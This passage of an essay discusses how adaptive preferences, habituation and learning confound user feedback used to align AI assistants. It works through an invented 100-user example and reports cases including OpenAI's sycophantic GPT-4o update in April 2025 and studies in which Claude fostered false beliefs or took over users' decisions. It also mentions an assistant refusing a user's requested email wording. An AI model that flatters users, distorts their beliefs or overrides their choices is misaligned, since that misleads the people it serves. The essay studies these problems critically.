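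A harder problem to fix is that distance doesn't depend on the kind of change. Bob could move equally far by learning something true, by acquiring a taste or by making the best of a loss. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention isn't enough where existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. With the women who stopped wanting a school because their village had none, a tutor that told them what schooling offers would use up its budget, while one that never mentioned the subject would use none. Kanwal and Tran allow other baselines, such as a human tutor in education, but a developer who chooses one is already deciding how much change is welcome.

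Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD for often recommending inaction, and their own limits do allow a system to do more. But those limits require more decisions about distances, budgets, baselines and what counts as an error, which they openly leave to later research. Developers would also have to infer people's preferences and beliefs, which can't be observed directly, from what they say and do.

Choosing a baseline is even harder when many people use the same system. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends Carroll and colleagues' work from a single user to a population, where the results also depend on how people are connected, how much they differ and how their environment changes. Suppose a developer estimates an assistant's influence on Bob by comparing him with a friend who has never used it. If everyone else the friend knows uses it, they will have passed some of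 its influence on to the friend, and the developer will underestimate its effect on Bob.

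## What goes wrong when one kind of change is taken for another

The company that shortened its assistant's answers must now decide whether to bring back long ones. Suppose it has 100 users: 25 like Anna, who came to want only what she could get, 25 like Bernard, who got used to the loss, 25 like Carla, who learned something, and 25 like David, whose taste changed. The invented numbers are the same as before. The tedium of a long answer takes 2 points from a user. A missing fact took 10 points from everyone at first, and everyone expected short answers to leave one out four times in ten.

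| What the company does, six months on | Result | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a rating | All 100 give 7 out of 10 | Everyone is content |
| Asks which kind of answer people prefer | 75 short, 25 long | Short answers win easily |
| Brings long answers back for a while, then asks | 50 short, 50 long | A tie |
| Also shows everyone that short answers omit a needed fact four times in ten | 25 short, 75 long | Long answers win easily |
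| Shows everyone instead that they do so only one time in ten | 100 short | Nobody needs long answers |

The comparison reveals the Bernards, who wanted long answers all along, and bringing long answers back reveals the Annas. The last two rows depend on what short answers really leave out, which feedback can't show. If the true figure is one in ten, Bernard loses only 1 point from a short answer and 2 from a long one, so he wanted long answers only because he was misinformed. In that case, checking the assistant's accuracy would change 50 votes, twice as many as bringing long answers back.

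A reward model would score short answers about 1.1 points higher than long ones if it were trained on the 75–25 vote, and would score them equally if it were trained on the 50–50 vote.

The tie also doesn't show how strongly people prefer one kind of answer. Once long answers are back, the Annas and Bernards prefer them by 2 points each, while the Carlas and Davids prefer short ones by only 1. If the company asked people to rate both kinds then, long answers would average 6.75 and short ones 6.25. Ratings can therefore show a difference that votes don't, but only if everyone means the same thing by a point.

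The example is this clear-cut because each user has gone through exactly one change and answers without error. If one answer in ten were wrong at random, the 75–25 vote would be 70–30. The example also assumes that every Anna recovers her old preference, that a period of long answers changes nobody else's preferences, and that nobody has left. If 20 of the Bernards had cancelled their subscriptions, 94 per cent of the remaining users would prefer short answers, and the update would look more successful.

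### Six tests

A company that doesn't know which kind of change each user has undergone can try several tests. The table lists the expected results for someone who has lost an option and now seems content without it.

| Test | Adaptive preference | Habituation | Learning | Change of taste | Main way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the option | Wants it again | Takes it back gladly, though the pleasure fades | Keeps the new preference | Keeps the new preference | Habit can outlast its cause, and the trial can itself teach people something |
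| Supply evidence against what a learner would have found out | No change, unless she talked herself into a false belief | No change | Switches back | No change | Whoever picks the evidence can steer the result |
| Compare instead of rate | Prefers what she has | Prefers what she lost | Prefers what she has | Prefers what she has | The wording can decide the answer |
| Re-anchor the scale | Rating stays high | Rating stays high | Rating stays high | Rating stays high | It detects only a change in how people use the numbers |
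| Wait and ask again | Lasts while the option is missing | Rating levels off, ranking stays the same | Lasts until better evidence arrives | Usually lasts | Being asked can change the answer |
| Ask for reasons | Finds fault with what she can't have | Is used to the loss but would take the option back | Cites a fact or an experience | Just likes it | People make up reasons |

Asking for reasons would be enough if everyone understood themselves and answered honestly. Otherwise, the company needs to use the first three tests together. It could also check for scale recalibration by re-anchoring the scale with vignettes, as health researchers do.

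The wording of a comparison can change people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), people chose between short drives in a simple game. Each move lost 1 point, a coin earned 1 and reaching the goal earned 50. One drive might have collected more points so far while the other showed better decisions, and either was a reasonable standard to judge by. Showing people the calculations for one standard, or training them to use it, made their choices match it closely. In some cases, changing only the question did too. The aim was to make feedback easier for algorithms to interpret, but a developer could use the same methods to get the answer it hoped for.

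Waiting before asking people to rate again has its own difficulty, because the repeated questions can themselves change people's opinions. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* reports a trial in which eight people re-rated 71 conversations with chatbots, about 44 hours later on average. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 fell. One participant had confidently passed on ChatGPT's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then found out that the policy had been repealed, so she had plainly learned something. Another said that the repeated questions had made her notice how affirming the chatbot was, and she became more critical of it. She may have been right, but most users never get such questions, so her second opinion doesn't show how theirs would develop.

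Asking for reasons is unreliable too, as Wu showed by getting people to defend replies they had rejected. But sometimes asking is necessary. *Recommended Selves* (2026) points out that behaviour doesn't reveal people's meta-preferences. The same click on a headline about a forgotten celebrity can come from someone who is glad to have found it or from someone who wishes she weren't so easily tempted.

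### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

OpenAI described in unusual detail what happened when it trusted its users' approval too much. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update based on the users' response. By Sunday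 27 April, it could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and accepted that it was "our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". A thumbs-up can mean that an answer helped someone or only that it pleased her, and a flattered user may not know which. Side-by-side comparisons might not have prevented the mistake, since OpenAI's trials routinely include them and most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the flattering chatbot. We can't tell from OpenAI's account how much the thumbs ratings contributed, because the company changed several things at once and calls its explanation an early assessment.

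In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when novelty wears off, as it did with the friendly chatbots. It would make things worse for the company that shortened its answers, because first-week ratings showed that all its users minded the loss, but by the sixth month the Bernards had got used to it.

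### High ratings and regret

If people often regretted conversations they had rated highly, developers would have a strong reason to discount ratings. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closest to measuring how often this happens. They used language models to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for three risks: that Claude would leave someone with false beliefs, make her moral judgments for her, or take over decisions that ought to express her own values. Severe cases of each appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

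They then examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had actually occurred. Approval was still above average when people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but far below average when they had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then saying "it wasn't me".

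These results don't show that people give high ratings to conversations they later regret. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so they could detect regret only if the user expressed it in that conversation, and those users mostly gave low ratings. Someone who gave a thumbs-up on Monday and regretted the conversation on Thursday would count as satisfied. The data also don't show how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. To find out, researchers would have to go back to the people who rated the conversations, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* did on a very small scale.

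The false beliefs are more worrying, because most people who had acted on them still held them. A developer who removed every conversation that someone regretted would leave these people's conversations, with their high ratings, in the training data. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research by Noshin and others that found that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy as it happens.

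Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, generated 32 replies to each, and had the reward model pick the best. The assistant took over about as often in the chosen replies as in replies picked at random. So the reward model didn't favour replies in which the assistant took over, as users' thumbs ratings suggested users did, but it didn't make those replies less likely to be chosen either.

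Flattery doesn't always distort people's decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested many kinds of decision and found that talking to an ordinary language model made people more accurate on average where there was a correct answer, even though the model was measurably sycophantic. It also brought their choices closer together, though a more sycophantic version did so less. The experiment found little evidence that users' own choice of model would make the distortion worse. These findings count against dismissing approval altogether. However, the study acknowledges that flattery may do more harm where people's identities are involved, and Sharma and colleagues found the highest risk in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

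### Filtering out the wrong people

A company that has made this mistake once might start to distrust anyone who has come to favour a restriction. Suppose it ignores every user who wanted long answers before the update and wants short ones now. This removes the Annas, but also the Carlas and the Davids, who changed their minds in the same direction. Only the 25 Bernards remain, and they all vote for long answers. The company then gives long answers to Carla, who has good reason to think she doesn't need them, and to David, who dislikes them.

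Even a filter that removed all the Annas and no one else would give a misleading count. Without them, short answers win by 50 to 25, but if long answers were brought back, the vote would be tied. The filter removes Anna's distorted vote but doesn't show what she would otherwise have wanted, even though the decision affects her as much as anyone.

Over longer periods, the same mistake leads to reward lock-in. Someone who no longer wants to defer to her husband about money could find her assistant still drafting messages that ask his permission. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* warns that lock-in could slow changes in a whole society's values if enough people use assistants tuned to preferences inferred in the past.

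Anyone who discounts these changes must also decide what to put in their place. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) examines the complaint that alignment subjects people to standards they don't share, as when an assistant refuses to gender a draft email as its user asked. If this is coercion, whoever set the rules is responsible, and the AI is only the means. Whether it is coercion depends on background conditions, presumably including how easily the user could switch to another assistant. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which wants AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist someone's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term good, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should define that good.

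### Aspirations above approval

In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) think developers should stop aligning AI to aggregated preferences and instead follow the aspirations people have when they reflect. People say they want accurate, honest assistants, but in the moment they reward agreement, so Kazeev and Phan propose a minimum standard, or "floor", that no vote could lower. An assistant would have to solve the user's problem as competently as possible, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Developers would check whether its forecasts come true and whether businesses that follow its plans succeed, because flattery can win users' approval without changing those outcomes.

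An assistant that optimises for outcomes might exaggerate a treatment's benefits to make patients more likely to take it. Kazeev and Phan call this the paternalism loophole. They close it by requiring the assistant to be honest even when a lie would benefit the patient, though it may still choose what to emphasise.

This approach gets a lot right in the case of the 100 users. The company would find out how often short answers omit a needed fact, which matters more to the vote than anything else. If it happens one time in ten, informing everyone ends the disagreement. But if it happens four times in ten, the approach gives the company no way to distinguish Anna from David, because neither is mistaken about the facts. Kazeev and Phan leave such matters of style and legitimate trade-offs to people's varying preferences, so when the company pools the votes, Anna's adapted vote still counts in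 full.

Kazeev and Phan do discuss adaptation on a larger scale. In Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, about nine in ten people told surveyors that getting a job through personal connections was common. Kazeev and Phan describe such attitudes as rational adaptations to corrupt institutions, and warn that an AI trained on them would help keep those institutions in place. This is close to Elster's complaint about the official who withholds the grapes. But these respondents were stating a belief about how people get jobs, not a preference for getting them that way. Someone who uses a cousin's influence because there is no other way to get hired may want fair hiring very much. Kazeev and Phan's figures on tolerance of bribery are better evidence, since fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said accepting a bribe at work was never justifiable.

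Kazeev and Phan also discuss two proposals by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. The first is to supply information hypothetically, by asking people what they would prefer if one of their beliefs were false. Kazeev and Phan think this would help, but that people's existing beliefs would still influence their answers. The second is to replace preference matching with standards negotiated among everyone affected. They object that some parties would bring unacceptable values to the negotiations. Adaptation creates another problem, because people who have learned to expect little may accept little in such negotiations, like the lace makers who regarded their work as a spare-time supplement.

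### Flourishing in place of preference

Others would stop using preferences as the measure of success. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that satisfying people's preferences may not improve their wellbeing once AI systems help to produce those preferences. Ruan would instead measure how much a system adds to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, compared with what would have happened without it, and how fairly it distributes the gains.

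Ruan's standard has the same advantage as Sen's capabilities, in that contentment can't conceal a loss. Removing long answers reduced what all 100 users could do, whether they minded or not. The standard would also count against an assistant that made people less able to think for themselves, however highly they rated it. It considers how gains and losses are distributed, so a large gain for most users wouldn't automatically outweigh a serious loss to a few. Below certain critical thresholds, no gain elsewhere could make up for a loss.

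Pooling under this standard means adding up effects on people's lives, so someone must first decide which effects count and where the thresholds lie. Ruan lists these choices and leaves the formal details to later work. The early version of Nussbaum's list implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish, which shows how badly such choices can go wrong when the people affected have no say. The standard might also give too little weight to David, whose new taste for brevity adds nothing to his capabilities. Kanwal and Tran try to avoid choosing between the two approaches by defining wellbeing to include both objective flourishing and satisfied preferences, but a developer would still have to decide what to do when these conflict.

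### Counting what people say

The best argument for taking stated preferences at face value is that nobody can be trusted to correct them. The company that shortened its answers saves money on every short one, so if it could decide whose preferences were adaptive, it would have a reason to fault the preferences of users like Bernard and accept those of users like Anna. Its users can complain about the assistant, but they can't easily challenge a diagnosis they never see. Barnes's warning about disabled people applies here too, since those in charge tend to be quickest to doubt the testimony of people whose lives they don't understand.

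Economists have had a similar argument about *preference purification*, the attempt to work out what people would choose if they reasoned without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, without explaining how that agent thinks. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by relying on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of an inner agent's reasoning. Even if this defence succeeds, it doesn't help with adaptation. Anna's preferences still fit together after she stops wanting long answers, so correcting everyone's inconsistencies would leave the vote at 75 to 25.

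Counting every answer as given isn't neutral, however, because somebody still chose to ask for a comparison instead of a rating, and to ask while long answers were unavailable. A single pooled result also overrides minorities. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found that people disagree about how human-like an AI should be and how strict its safeguards should be, and that even people who value truthfulness define it in conflicting ways. It concludes that RLHF lets the majority's preferences absorb the minority's. The Bernards would get short answers because 75 other people wanted them, a third of whom did so only because long answers were no longer available.

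For something like the length of an answer, the company could avoid most of these problems by giving each user a setting. OpenAI's first statement similarly promised a choice of personalities, because no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. With a setting, users like Bernard could get what they want without taking anything from users like David. Anna could also choose long answers again, so her old preference could return without anyone having to work out why it had changed. But some people would never open the menu, just as many commuters never tried another route until the strike, so the company might have to switch everyone to long answers for a week first. The company would also need to tell users how often short answers leave something out. A setting doesn't help when one decision has to apply to everyone, such as who gets a kidney or how strict an assistant's safeguards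 against dangerous requests should be.
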